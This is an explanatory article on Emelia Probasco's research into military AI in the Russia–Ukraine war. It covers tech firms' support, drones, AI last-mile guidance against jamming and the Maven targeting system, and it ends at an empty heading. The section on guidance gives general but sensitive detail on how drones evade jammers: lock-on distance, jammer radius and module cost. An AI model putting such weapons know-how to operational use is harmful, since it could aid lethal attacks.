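# Emelia Probasco on battlefield AI in the Russia–Ukraine war

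## Probasco's work on Ukraine and the terms it uses

Emelia Probasco is a former US Navy officer who studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI). She has published most of that work through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Since October 2022, eight months after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, she has written about the American companies that supplied Ukraine with communications and software, the cheap drones that Ukrainian soldiers fly, and the software that helps military staffs choose targets. She writes mostly for people in Washington, and mostly about what the US military should learn.

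According to CSET's staff page *Emelia Probasco*, she graduated from the US Naval Academy, studied at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and served as a surface warfare officer, an officer who works aboard warships, with two deployments to the Indo-Pacific. She wrote speeches for the Chief of Naval Operations at the Pentagon and taught political science at the Naval Academy. She then ran communications at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which does research for the US military, before joining CSET as a senior fellow. She is now a non-resident senior fellow there. In 2024 she was also advising the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, according to a CSET event announcement. The same office co-hosted the drone conference behind one of her main reports on Ukraine.

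### Writings that bear on the war

- October 2022: "Big Tech Goes to War", an article in *Foreign Affairs* with Christine Fox, a former acting deputy secretary of defense.
- May 2023: a report on a closed workshop about US technology companies in Ukraine, by Fox and Probasco (2023), *Volunteer Force*.
- November 2023: CSET's *The Future of Drones in Ukraine*, Probasco's account of a conference in Warsaw.
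- Between the Warsaw report and August 2024: an opinion piece in *Breaking Defense* with her CSET colleague Sam Bresnick, on American technology giants in conflicts such as the one in Ukraine.
- August 2024: a study of how a US Army corps developed its targeting software, by Probasco (2024), *Building the Tech Coalition*.
- October 2024: a conference paper on the safety of military decision software, by Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*.
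- April 2025: a longer brief on the same subject, by Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), *AI for Military Decision-Making*.
- 2025: an opinion piece in *War on the Rocks* with Minji Jang, on autonomous drones and the future military use of AI.
- July 2026: a study of what such software could do apart from choosing targets, by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), *Beyond Targeting*.
- September 2026: CSET's *Coalition Operations* (2026), which she wrote with Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn, on the same kind of software in alliances.

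Probasco's earlier pieces, up to the one in *Breaking Defense*, start from Ukraine, while the later ones focus on the US military. Her 2024 Army study covers the American case in a series with Johns Hopkins APL, and the laboratory covered Ukrainian technology in *Wizard Warfare* (2025). In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Delta, Ukraine's shared battlefield map, alongside Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems and Chinese experiments. They used the American system, Maven, as their baseline because they had the most direct access to it. Even at the 2023 workshop on Ukraine, participants spent much of their effort on what companies would do in a war over Taiwan.

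### What her evidence can show

For *Volunteer Force*, Fox and Probasco convened a group of fourteen made up of US business leaders and former government leaders in roughly equal numbers, several CSET researchers and a representative of the British defence ministry. They talked under the Chatham House Rule, which lets those present repeat a remark but not reveal who made it. A meeting like this is a good way to learn why executives acted before they had contracts and what annoyed them about the Pentagon, but it is weak evidence of whether their products changed the fighting, because the executives were describing their own contribution and the group, as Fox and Probasco describe it, included no Ukrainian official. Fox and Probasco wrote that the full impact of commercial digital services on the war was still under study, though they thought it clear that those services were helping Ukraine.

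The Warsaw conference offered accounts from much closer to the front. Its roughly 200 attendees included drone operators, Ukrainian commanders and officials, and drone company executives. The Defense Innovation Unit hosted it with Brave1, the Ukrainian government body that connects drone makers with the army. Probasco says her report tries to capture attendees' stories and is not a definitive account of the war. Operators know first-hand how drones fail, so their stories are good evidence on that subject. She heard anecdotes about whether cheap drones were affecting the course of the war, but no assessment. Some of the numbers also come from a single person. One speaker estimated that friendly fire had caused half of the early drone losses, which surprised many in the room. The estimate suggests that the problem was serious, but it is not a measured rate. The setting also affects how much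 weight the accounts deserve, because speakers were trying to attract foreign companies and at one point offered them a "Battle Tested in Ukraine" sticker.

Probasco's firmest evidence concerns an American unit, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and what it took to build the corps's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. Between June 2023 and February 2024, her team interviewed current and former members of the corps, officials in the Pentagon's intelligence office and contractors. The team also watched soldiers and engineers work together during a development exercise, and consulted press reports, contract announcements and company data. Because the system was in operational use, Probasco left out the details of how units apply it. The study therefore provides useful evidence about contracts, leadership and the habits of engineers, but very little about what the software did in a war.

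She also speaks in public, though seldom on Ukraine alone. At the 2024 CSET event, she, Bresnick and Ngor Luong discussed what technology companies had done for Ukraine and what that might mean for Taiwan. That October she talked about the American system on the podcast of the Modern War Institute at West Point, in an episode CSET lists as *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024). Most of the 2026 press comments that CSET lists concern US operations against Iran and the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Such comments help date an expert's opinions but add no new observations of the war.

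### From a drone video to an artillery strike

Much of the vocabulary in these writings comes from the targeting cycle. Probasco lists its steps as the 18th Airborne Corps practises them: soldiers find, identify and locate possible targets, keep only those that are lawful and valid, rank them, assign each to a firing unit and fire. Analysts then assess the damage.

Suppose a small drone films a shape under some trees, a few kilometres behind the Russian line. Someone watching the video has to recognise the shape as a howitzer and not a tractor, and work out its coordinates. Someone has to check that it is a lawful target and that a strike would not put civilians at undue risk. Because shells are scarce, a commander weighs it against the day's other targets. An officer finds a battery that is within range and has the right ammunition, the commander approves, and the battery fires. The drone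 stays overhead so its pilot can see where the shells land.

Artillery spotting, one of the drone missions that attendees in Warsaw discussed most, does not require AI, and the tools they described were often simple. A spotter might send a short message through an encrypted app, or use Kropyva, a tablet-based command program, or the more advanced Delta. Probasco noted that Ukrainian pilots entered coordinates by hand, while attendees believed that Russian drones sent theirs digitally, which is faster and less prone to human error.

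### Where AI enters, and where people decide

AI can enter this cycle at several points, and public discussion tends to treat them as one. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) criticize this in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They sort military systems by function and argue that a criticism that holds for one type often does not apply to another. Three of their categories are enough to cover Probasco's work on Ukraine.

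The earliest point is the combining of intelligence. Software gathers drone video, satellite images, radar tracks and written reports, links the items that concern the same place, and marks shapes that look like military equipment. Wood and colleagues cite MetaConstellation, a product of the American data company Palantir, in which computer-vision models search imagery for objects while language software searches text. They add that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without checking it. In the example, the software would draw a box around the shape under the trees and bring up an earlier satellite image of the same spot. An analyst then makes a factual decision, accepting or rejecting the label "howitzer". If the analyst gets it wrong, everyone later in the cycle works from the mistake.

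A decision support system goes on from there to what one might do about the howitzer. Software of this general type dates from the 1970s, and there is no single agreed definition of the AI-enabled kind. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe it by six functions:

1. It ingests data of many kinds and keeps them in an up-to-date store.
2. It generates information suited to each user's role.
3. It enables users to build their own displays and reports.
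4. It automates many of the steps that carry out a decision.
5. It shares its store, in whole or in part, with other authorised users.
6. It interfaces directly with existing military systems, so that nobody has to retype the data.

The commander's screen might now show the howitzer near the top of a ranked list of targets, with two suitable batteries listed beside it and a fire order already drafted. People decide whether to strike, when and with what. The Maven Smart System sends the order to the guns only after a human approves it.

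Since ingesting data is the first function on that list, combining intelligence is part of decision support, and Wood and colleagues also classify it that way. One product can do both jobs, but it helps to distinguish them because they require different judgements. An officer can correctly identify a howitzer and still be wrong to fire at it. There is also disagreement about how much the officer's approval is worth. Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems have escaped scrutiny because of a flawed presumption that they leave the human role intact. Probasco's concern is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

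Guiding a weapon is a separate task, as when an FPV drone rather than an artillery battery attacks the howitzer. FPV stands for "first-person view". The pilot wears a headset that shows what the drone's camera sees, and can fly the drone and its explosive charge straight into the howitzer. These drones are cheap, and small enough for a soldier to carry on their back. Because they depend on radio, they are vulnerable to electronic warfare, which involves jamming or faking an enemy's radio and navigation signals. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Russian jamming targets the satellite signals that drones use to navigate. Jamming can also cut the pilot's link to the drone, so that the pilot loses the picture and usually the drone.

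Last-mile guidance addresses that problem. Typically, the pilot marks the howitzer on the screen while the picture is still good, and software on board follows the marked shape and steers the drone over the last stretch, whether or not the link survives. Max Hunder of Reuters reported in *Ukraine Rolls Out Dozens of AI Systems* (2024) that Ukraine was using dozens of domestically made systems to get drones to their targets without a pilot's control. The pilot still chooses the target and commits the drone, but does so early, and nobody can call the drone back once the link has gone. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly writes in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that such systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own.

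Two of Probasco's remarks can seem contradictory unless these uses are kept separate. In May 2023 she and Fox wrote that a single chief executive could provide Ukraine with state-of-the-art AI processing within days, referring to companies' data services. Six months later she reported from Warsaw that "AI is not yet a part of the picture", referring to small drones, whose operators were tired of hearing AI promised to them. The Warsaw remark is now out of date. By June 2026 Ukraine was using AI for many battlefield jobs, including flying drones at targets, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026).

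### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. It governs how the US military develops and uses autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, partly to make failures rarer and less harmful. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported for the Pentagon that commanders and operators must use such weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive has no authority over Ukraine's forces.

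The 2012 text, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted when it came out, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Under this definition, a drone that searches a tree line and chooses a howitzer to attack is an autonomous weapon system, but a drone that steers itself into a howitzer its pilot chose is not, because the pilot selected the target.

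In a footnote to the description of Maven in her 2024 Army study, Probasco names the directive as the foremost of several Pentagon policies on the responsible use of AI. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the directive covers weapon systems but not decision-support software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. If they are right, the rule people cite most often in this debate applies to the drone with last-mile guidance but not to the software that put the howitzer on the commander's list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close part of that gap by treating the whole software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

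The directive is also under revision. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, required the defense secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary to ask what would offset the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force.

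## Technology companies and drones in Ukraine

### What the companies supplied

On 26 February 2022, two days into the invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. Musk replied the same day that it was active. Fox and Probasco begin their Foreign Affairs article *Big Tech Goes to War* (2022) with this exchange. American firms had worked in earlier wars, as when Ford built B-24 bombers and Kellogg, Brown and Root ran bases in Iraq and Afghanistan. The US government had hired those firms, but many of the technology companies in Ukraine acted without a contract or a government plan.

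Their contributions varied a good deal:

- SpaceX provided communications through Starlink. When Russia tried to jam the service, the company fended off the attacks with a quick and fairly simple code update.
- Microsoft set up teams to defend Ukrainian agencies against cyberattacks, and used legal and technical means to take down internet launching points that Russian attackers were using. In April 2022 it published a report tying particular attacks to Russian units, ahead of US Cyber Command's own announcement in July.
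- Primer, a Silicon Valley start-up, adapted its software to analyse news and social media, and to capture and translate the unencrypted voice messages of Russian commanders.
- Clearview AI, which mostly sells facial recognition to US police, offered it to help identify victims and war criminals and to counter disinformation.
- Planet, Capella Space and Maxar supplied satellite images, which informed ground operations and, through Twitter and the news, foreign opinion.

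Only Primer's and Clearview's contributions were plainly AI. The others were mostly bandwidth, images and network defence. Clearview's role has since grown. The Spectator Australia reports that about 230,000 Russian soldiers have been identified with Clearview's software. The figure has no error rate, which matters because a false match could mark the wrong person as a war criminal.

Fox and Probasco thought the companies acted from self-interest as well as conviction. All of them had past or planned business with the US government and reason to stay on good terms with it. Microsoft made its products safer everywhere by fixing the vulnerabilities that Russian hackers found. Maxar gave images to news agencies under its "Data Philanthropy" programme, and some firms mentioned Ukraine in their reports to investors. Individual executives mattered too, most visibly Musk. Fox and Probasco inferred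 these motives largely from public statements and business interests, so their account is plausible but cannot show which motive was strongest.

### Starlink over Crimea

By October 2022 Ukraine's armed forces depended on Starlink, and therefore on Musk. He had turned down a Ukrainian request to activate the service in Crimea, reportedly because of his own assessment of the risk of Russian escalation. He had also gone back and forth on whether SpaceX would keep paying for the service. Fox and Probasco were troubled that a private company was settling such questions independently of any government's policy.

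Accounts of Musk's Crimea decision differ. According to a caption in the University of Copenhagen's *Digital infrastructure reshapes the logic of war*, he switched off existing coverage, while Fox and Probasco write that he declined to turn it on. In both accounts one executive decided where an army could communicate, but cutting a service that soldiers are already using would be much more dangerous to them than refusing to extend it.

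Not all of this help was free. The Belfer Center's *Starlink and the Russia-Ukraine War* reports that SpaceX first offered Starlink at low cost and later sought US funding for it. According to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, Western governments paid a significant portion of the equipment and maintenance costs. If so, they were paying for much of the service but did not set its limits.

In 2022 Fox and Probasco mainly proposed that senior officials and executives talk regularly, so that each side would know in advance when a company would help and when it would not. They pointed to US Space Command, which had brought nine space companies into its "commercial integration cells", and to the centres through which companies and government have exchanged warnings about cyberattacks since 2003.

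### What executives wanted from the Pentagon

*Volunteer Force*, the 2023 workshop report, gave more attention to contracts. The business leaders at the workshop told Fox and Probasco that companies had moved in days, sometimes hours, while the Pentagon's buying procedures made it hard to bring new technology into a war in time. One participant said, "The U.S. doesn't have a technology problem, it has an acquisition problem."

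They blamed a system built around hardware. Software needs a different working relationship between buyer and supplier, and a company new to the Pentagon may have no existing contract to build on. Even with a contract and money in place, the process can take so long and cost so much that small start-ups drop out. Participants also complained that officials treated anyone from industry as a "dirty contractor" out for more money. In Ukraine, informal contacts had filled some of the gap, including with diplomats and police who helped protect American employees targeted by Russia. But goodwill has a limit, and one participant said that companies are prepared to compete but cannot compete with "free" for long.

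The workshop was partly a group of suppliers asking the Pentagon to buy faster. Sean Gourley, the founder of Primer and one of the executives Fox and Probasco had singled out in 2022, attended. No serving US official was there to defend the Pentagon's caution, for which Fox and Probasco themselves saw good reasons. Participants wanted current officials at a second workshop but noted that the law would make this difficult.

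### Why Taiwan would be different

The same participants doubted that companies would volunteer so readily again. Helping Ukraine had been easy to justify to employees and shareholders. Russia had plainly violated international law, its economy was fairly weak, and allied bases and company offices were nearby. For Taiwan, one participant said, "the cost is high and the imperative is unclear." Executives wanted a clearer message from the United States, international agreement, sanctions law that would simplify their choices, and people and equipment in place before a war began. One participant's company had already opened an office in Taiwan.

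Bresnick and Probasco's 2024 op-ed, *In a Taiwan conflict, tough choices could come for Big Tech*, supports this doubt with figures. Microsoft, Apple and Google had earned about 1 percent of their revenue in Russia. Apple and Tesla earned around 20 percent of theirs in China, where Apple also made 95 percent of its hardware and Tesla reportedly built more than half its electric cars. Apple offers the clearest comparison because it appears in both sets of revenue figures. Microsoft's exposure to China is largely in research laboratories.

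The op-ed draws on a CSET study of eighteen companies that had helped Ukraine. None had significant economic ties to Russia. Eight had notable ties to China: Apple, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft most of all, then Google, Cisco, Oracle and Cloudflare. The other ten had few or none, including Planet, Capella, Maxar, Primer, Clearview and SpaceX. The problem is therefore narrower than "Big Tech" suggests, and falls mostly on the firms that secure networks and store government data, much less on those that supply images and communications. SpaceX is harder to classify because its chief executive also runs Tesla. The study cautions that these ties show what a company could lose but do not predict what it would do.

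Bresnick and Probasco proposed that the government should be able to contract quickly for what it needs in a crisis, instead of waiting for companies to offer it. They also proposed that it should have several suppliers, including alternatives to SpaceX for launches and satellite communications, and that it should support companies that already plan, for business reasons, to reduce their exposure to China, as Apple was doing by moving some iPhone production to India.

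Bresnick and Probasco opposed forcing companies out of China altogether, partly because commercial ties may restrain both governments, and cutting them would leave both with less to lose by going to war. But gradual withdrawal also weakens that restraint, though more slowly. The freer American companies are to help Taiwan, the less restraint remains, and Bresnick and Probasco do not say how much of it they would give up.

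### Do contracts give the state control?

In *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (2025), Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues doubt that better purchasing would solve the problem. Older arms manufacturers delivered equipment that the state then controlled, but a company such as Palantir keeps proprietary control of the software officers use to see the battlefield, and so becomes part of how they make decisions. Its market value may also depend on how well its products seem to perform in war, which gives it interests that the state does not share. Bienvenue and colleagues write that private firms have tried to shape what intelligence Ukraine thought it needed.

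A contract can address some of these problems by fixing the price, the duration, the area of coverage and the notice a company must give before withdrawing. If an enforceable contract had promised service in Crimea, Musk could not have treated the decision as his own. But payment alone does not secure such terms, as the Western payments for Starlink suggest. It also matters who signs the contract. The Pentagon later contracted with SpaceX for services in Ukraine, which gives Washington a claim on the company, but Kyiv benefits only as long as Washington presses that claim on its behalf.

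Software is harder because an ordinary service contract does not let an army inspect the code, run it without the vendor or move its data to a competitor. Those rights have to be written into the contract, and the 2024 op-ed does not discuss them. Having several suppliers helps most where one product can replace another. Planet's images can replace Maxar's, but a headquarters cannot easily change its planning software during a battle. Ukraine responded by building Delta, its shared battlefield map, and Bienvenue and colleagues accept that this preserved some sovereign control. Their argument is strongest on dependence and weaker on commanders losing control of decisions, since they describe no case in which a vendor's software overrode a Ukrainian commander.

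### What Probasco heard in Warsaw

Attendees at the drone conference in November 2023 said that signing a contract with a European drone maker would take four to five months, while signing with the Chinese company DJI took a few days, according to Probasco's report for CSET. Ukrainian operators also liked DJI's drones for their cameras, data links and price, which was under $10,000 for some models. One participant claimed that DJI sold equally to Russia. American vendors said they had waited almost half a year for a contract, delivered within weeks, and then heard senior leaders complain about the delay.

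Speed mattered because drones quickly became outdated. Several attendees said that a drone that worked three months earlier might no longer be useful at the front. One participant said Ukraine had gone from seven domestic drone companies to 200 in about a year, with dozens under government contract. Manufacturers sent drones directly to pilots, heard what had gone wrong and changed the design. This led to much experimentation but little coordination, which Probasco thought might be acceptable for a time.

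Drone losses were heavy, and jamming was so common that even pilots with less experience blamed it whenever a drone disappeared. They were sometimes wrong, because pilots also crashed drones, batteries exploded, and soldiers shot down their own side's drones when they could not tell whose they were. Some commercial drones had to be modified before use so that an automatic update from the manufacturer would not disable them.

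One speaker said that drones had taken a quarter of Ukraine's war budget that August. Nobody there offered a measure of what that money had achieved, but Kasapoğlu's *Ukraine's Drone War* cites later estimates that drones caused 70 to 80 percent of both sides' killed and wounded in 2025. These estimates cover drones in general, most of them under a pilot's control, so they don't measure the effect of AI. Kasapoğlu also finds that Ukraine still relies heavily on Chinese parts.

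One operator in Warsaw did not want any "AI nonsense". Some developers, however, expected AI to matter later, particularly for navigating by camera when jamming blocked satellite signals. Probasco judged that AI's combat potential for Ukrainian drones remained unproven.

Seven months later, in June 2024, the same hosts held a second forum in Krakow. CSET does not list the report on that meeting among Probasco's publications, so the report's judgements cannot be assumed to be hers. Interest had clearly grown, with engineers spending two days at a hackathon trying to build last-mile guidance for FPV drones. Yet CSET still found it unclear how much AI either side was using. Speakers praised computer vision without describing the models, their reliability or the processors they would run on. Sometimes it was not clear whether "autonomy" meant AI or a manually programmed flight path.

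### How last-mile guidance gets round jamming

A jammer broadcasts powerful radio energy on the frequencies a drone uses and drowns out the pilot's signal. Around valuable equipment, Russian units set up portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to Kateryna Bondar's 2025 report for CSIS. An ordinary FPV drone therefore tends to lose its pilot on the final approach. Last-mile guidance ends the drone's need for the radio before it enters that zone. Bondar describes two Ukrainian systems, VGI-9 and one made by the company The Fourth Law, which together show the sequence:

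1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by radio. VGI-9 displays the strength of the signal against the noise, and if jamming begins on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through it.
2. While the target is in view and the drone is still outside the jammed zone, the pilot finds it in a magnified part of the picture and locks on. In The Fourth Law's system, one switch does this and puts a red square around the target.
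3. One algorithm then tracks the target from moment to moment while another flies the drone. A neural network keeps refining the target's outline.
4. The drone flies into the target. Its camera and computer are both on board, so it no longer needs a signal that the jammer could drown out. If the link happens to survive, a VGI-9 pilot can still make small corrections.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that The Fourth Law's computer takes over for the last 500 metres. This works against a jammer with a 300-metre radius because the drone locks on about 200 metres before it comes within range.

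Onboard guidance also helps where there is no jamming. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and the pilot's video can lag by two to three seconds. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 33 metres in two seconds, so a pilot steering by delayed video aims at where the truck used to be. The Fourth Law's module, a camera and a small computer board, costs only about $50 to $100.

The pilot still has to get the drone within sight of the target, and Russia's larger jammers cover a much wider area than portable ones. Cruise mode helps only if the drone comes out of the jamming on a useful course. Fog, snow and darkness degrade the picture. A small battery and a cheap processor limit the software, and CSET's Krakow report warned that models small enough to run on such hardware may be less reliable. Bondar's interviewees expected to hit a tank, but not necessarily in the weak spot where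 a hit would destroy it.

Decoys are another possible defense against guided drones. Bondar says AI can spot decoys that fool the human eye, but she also lists decoys and camouflage among the things that confuse recognition software, which is why developers keep retraining it. Interest in decoys seems to have risen as confidence in jamming has fallen. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian article on AI guidance, covers both decoys and jamming.

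### How far AI guidance has spread

Bondar's best-known finding is that one or two AI-guided drones can often do what used to take eight or nine drones. She also reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. These findings are close to being the same piece of evidence, because if each drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, a unit needs on average 1/*p* drones per hit. It would need about eight drones at a 12 percent chance and 1.3 at a 75 percent chance.

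How much guidance helps depends on the pilot's skill. Bondar writes that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without it, so they use two or three drones per hit. Guidance saves them one or two of those drones, but it saves ordinary pilots many more, which fits her report that soldiers can learn the automated functions in less than a day. Her figures come from interviews with military organisations and companies. Several interviewees agreed on them, so a substantial improvement is likely, but interviews are weaker evidence than a trial, and companies that sell guidance modules have a commercial interest in the results.

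The technology was also still rare. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Probasco's remark from Warsaw that AI was not yet in the picture would have matched most operators' experience for at least another year.

By October 2026, however, dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's guided drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, according to NPR. Its reporter watched a test in which a pilot selected a moving car, saw the lock confirmed and let go of the control stick while the drone flew itself to the target. This was a company demonstration, and NPR mentions no jamming during the flight, so the test shows that the handover works but not how often it works at the front. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, described Ukraine's drones in June as "still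 mostly flown by pilots". Neither he nor NPR gives the share of drones that carry AI guidance.

Cory Alpert, in The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), says that Ukraine's Hornet drones reportedly struck supply routes around Mariupol "without human intervention". Whether the drones chose their own targets, or only that nobody steered them after lock-on, is unclear from his opinion column, which relays other reports. The Fourth Law's test chief told NPR that people select the target. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) reports that drones find, follow and destroy targets themselves, but that Ukrainian soldiers say people still make the decision to attack. These accounts come from makers and users, and outsiders have few ways to check them in combat.

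There is still pressure to hand more of the decision to AI. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, places Ukraine at the centre of that race. Probasco commented on the wider competition in autonomous weapons for a New York Times article in April. CSET's *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026) lists the article but does not quote her. Ukraine's stated principle is still to keep a human in the loop on combat decisions, but Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that AI systems could eventually outpace the people supervising them.

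## Targeting software and its lessons for the US military

The Maven Smart System helps people at a headquarters choose which attacks to make, whereas a guided drone carries out an attack that a person has already chosen. Probasco has studied the system more closely than any other military AI. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps turned the system into an artillery tool during its Scarlet Dragon exercises.

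### How Maven works

Probasco's 2024 study outlines the process, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* adds some of the steps, drawing on public demonstrations, press reporting and unpublished documents from Palantir, the main contractor.

1. Data comes in from satellites, drones, radar and written reports. Without Maven, the Army staff who coordinate artillery have no easy access to satellite images. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.
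2. Computer-vision models search the images for likely targets and put a yellow box around each one. Users choose which models to run.
3. Intelligence analysts check the boxes and accept or reject the labels.
4. An officer selects a target and compares the units that could strike it. The software ranks them, and the officer can weigh distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The request goes up the chain of command. Once a commander approves it, the software sends the order to the artillery's own command system, and the unit fires.
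6. Analysts examine the damage and store their assessment in Maven.

The main AI in Probasco's account is the computer vision in step 2. Much of the rest is ordinary workflow software, which passes a request to the next person without anyone retyping it. That saves time and prevents copying errors, so a faster targeting cell does not in itself show how good the AI is.

### Maven, Delta and the war in Ukraine

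The corps sent troops to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion. Probasco mentions this to show how quickly the corps deploys, but does not say what Maven did there. She interviewed Palantir engineers who had worked with the corps on several deployments abroad, but does not name the countries. Her study therefore cannot show whether American officers used Maven to find targets for Ukraine.

The journalist Katrina Manson has interviewed many of the people who built the system. Probasco cites her 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek article for a soldier's early judgment that the software did not work. CSIS relies on her later book, *Project Maven*, for details of Central Command's version and the language models added since, but does not discuss Ukraine.

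Delta, Ukraine's shared battlefield map, does similar work, though Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that such systems differ substantially. One difference may be how they began. Maven started with a memo from the deputy defense secretary, whereas CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* traces Ukraine's situational-awareness software to grassroots projects between 2014 and 2022.

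Palantir has supplied both the United States and Ukraine. It provides Maven's screens and workflow, and its MetaConstellation software does part of the same job for Ukraine. But one American corps spent years adapting Maven to its own procedures, so its results are weak evidence of how well Delta or MetaConstellation works for a Ukrainian brigade.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco's best-known finding is that about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US military history.

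A staff cut of that size is plausible if most of the 2,000 were moving information around. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview CSIS quotes that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software took over all the gathering, 60 people could do the analysis that once occupied 2,000. Cukor was speaking loosely and has an interest in the project's reputation, but his estimate shows how software could allow a very large staff cut without being cleverer than an analyst.

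Probasco drew on interviews, an exercise her team watched, and data that the corps shared. The corps was a formal partner in the research, along with CSET and Johns Hopkins APL. The partnership gave Probasco access that few outsiders get, but it also means that people with a stake in Maven's success supplied much of the evidence.

The comparison covers staffing and speed. Probasco does not define "performance" precisely or give an error rate for either cell, so it is unclear whether the 20 people made more mistakes than the 2,000. The Iraq cell also worked in a real war, while the corps trained against practice targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place the result in 2022, while CSIS links it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. Because the date is uncertain and the software changed every few months, it is unclear which version was used.

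### A thousand decisions an hour

According to Probasco, Army leaders hope to go further and have firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and the ones they dismiss. That is an average of one decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people split the work evenly, with one person per decision, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to look at every target, each person would have 36 seconds.

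Approval is harder to delegate. If the staff dismissed nine in ten candidate targets, a single commander would still receive 100 requests an hour, or one every 36 seconds, which would leave little time for judgement. The commander could delegate some approvals, but more people would then need the authority and training to order a strike.

CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. That is about 42 an hour across the whole force. The Army's goal is a much faster pace than any reported from that war, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the goal also counts rejected targets. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but gives no accuracy figures to support this.

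### How the corps built it

The corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. By 2022 the software was central to the corps's targeting. Probasco's 2024 study is mostly about how that happened.

The corps worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, timed to match its regular exercises. The exercises began with basic simulations and ended with units firing live rounds. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work for the artillery, could set goals for each cycle instead of writing fixed requirements years ahead. If a feature did not help, soldiers found out at the next exercise and the developers changed it. The corps could adjust its own procedures at the same time. When shifting weather made one algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it.

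Engineers from the companies also worked beside soldiers in exercises and on deployments, where they taught them to use the system and heard their complaints immediately. Probasco thinks this contact probably explains why the screens were easy to use and the workflow matched the corps's existing procedures. The contact also seems to have changed how soldiers judged the AI. At first they doubted it in general, but with experience they learned to switch off particular algorithms when accuracy fell.

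This work depended on contracts that did not fix the product and the supplier in advance. About 70 percent of the money came through a broad agency announcement, an open call for research proposals that let the team change direction. A contractor, ECS Federal, found software companies, hired them as subcontractors and dropped them when necessary. At times two companies did the same job so that the corps could compare the results. Palantir began as a subcontractor. Probasco confirmed 21 participating companies, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Maven team had managed its contracts successfully, and mainly asked it to write down its methods so that others could use them.

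This was far quicker than the contracting that companies in Ukraine complained about, but some of the speed came at the companies' expense. Several worked before their contracts were final, and some took a loss. Probasco treats this as evidence that contractors were not just after money. They could equally have been investing, since a company that loses money on an early version may win a much larger contract later. Small start-ups can seldom afford to do this, so a process meant to bring in new companies may still favour those with cash to spare.

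Probasco also gives much of the credit to a few leaders, including Cukor and O'Callaghan, who understood operations, technology and purchasing. Someone with all three kinds of knowledge can see what an artillery unit needs, judge whether software can provide it and find a contract that allows the attempt. General Erik Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged Cukor and O'Callaghan on how efficiently the corps could find and strike targets rather than on development milestones. That gave them room to change the plan, but moving the project from intelligence analysis to artillery caused friction because it took money that intelligence officials had expected to spend.

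Probasco's account of this one success is convincing, but it is less clear which parts another unit would need to copy, because she doesn't compare it with a similar project that failed. She does note that earlier studies of rapid military projects found many of the same factors, including flexible contracts, strong sponsors and direct contact with users. But the 18th Airborne Corps deploys at short notice and had powerful supporters in the Pentagon. An ordinary unit with a 90-day cycle but no such support might get a different result.

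### From one corps to every command

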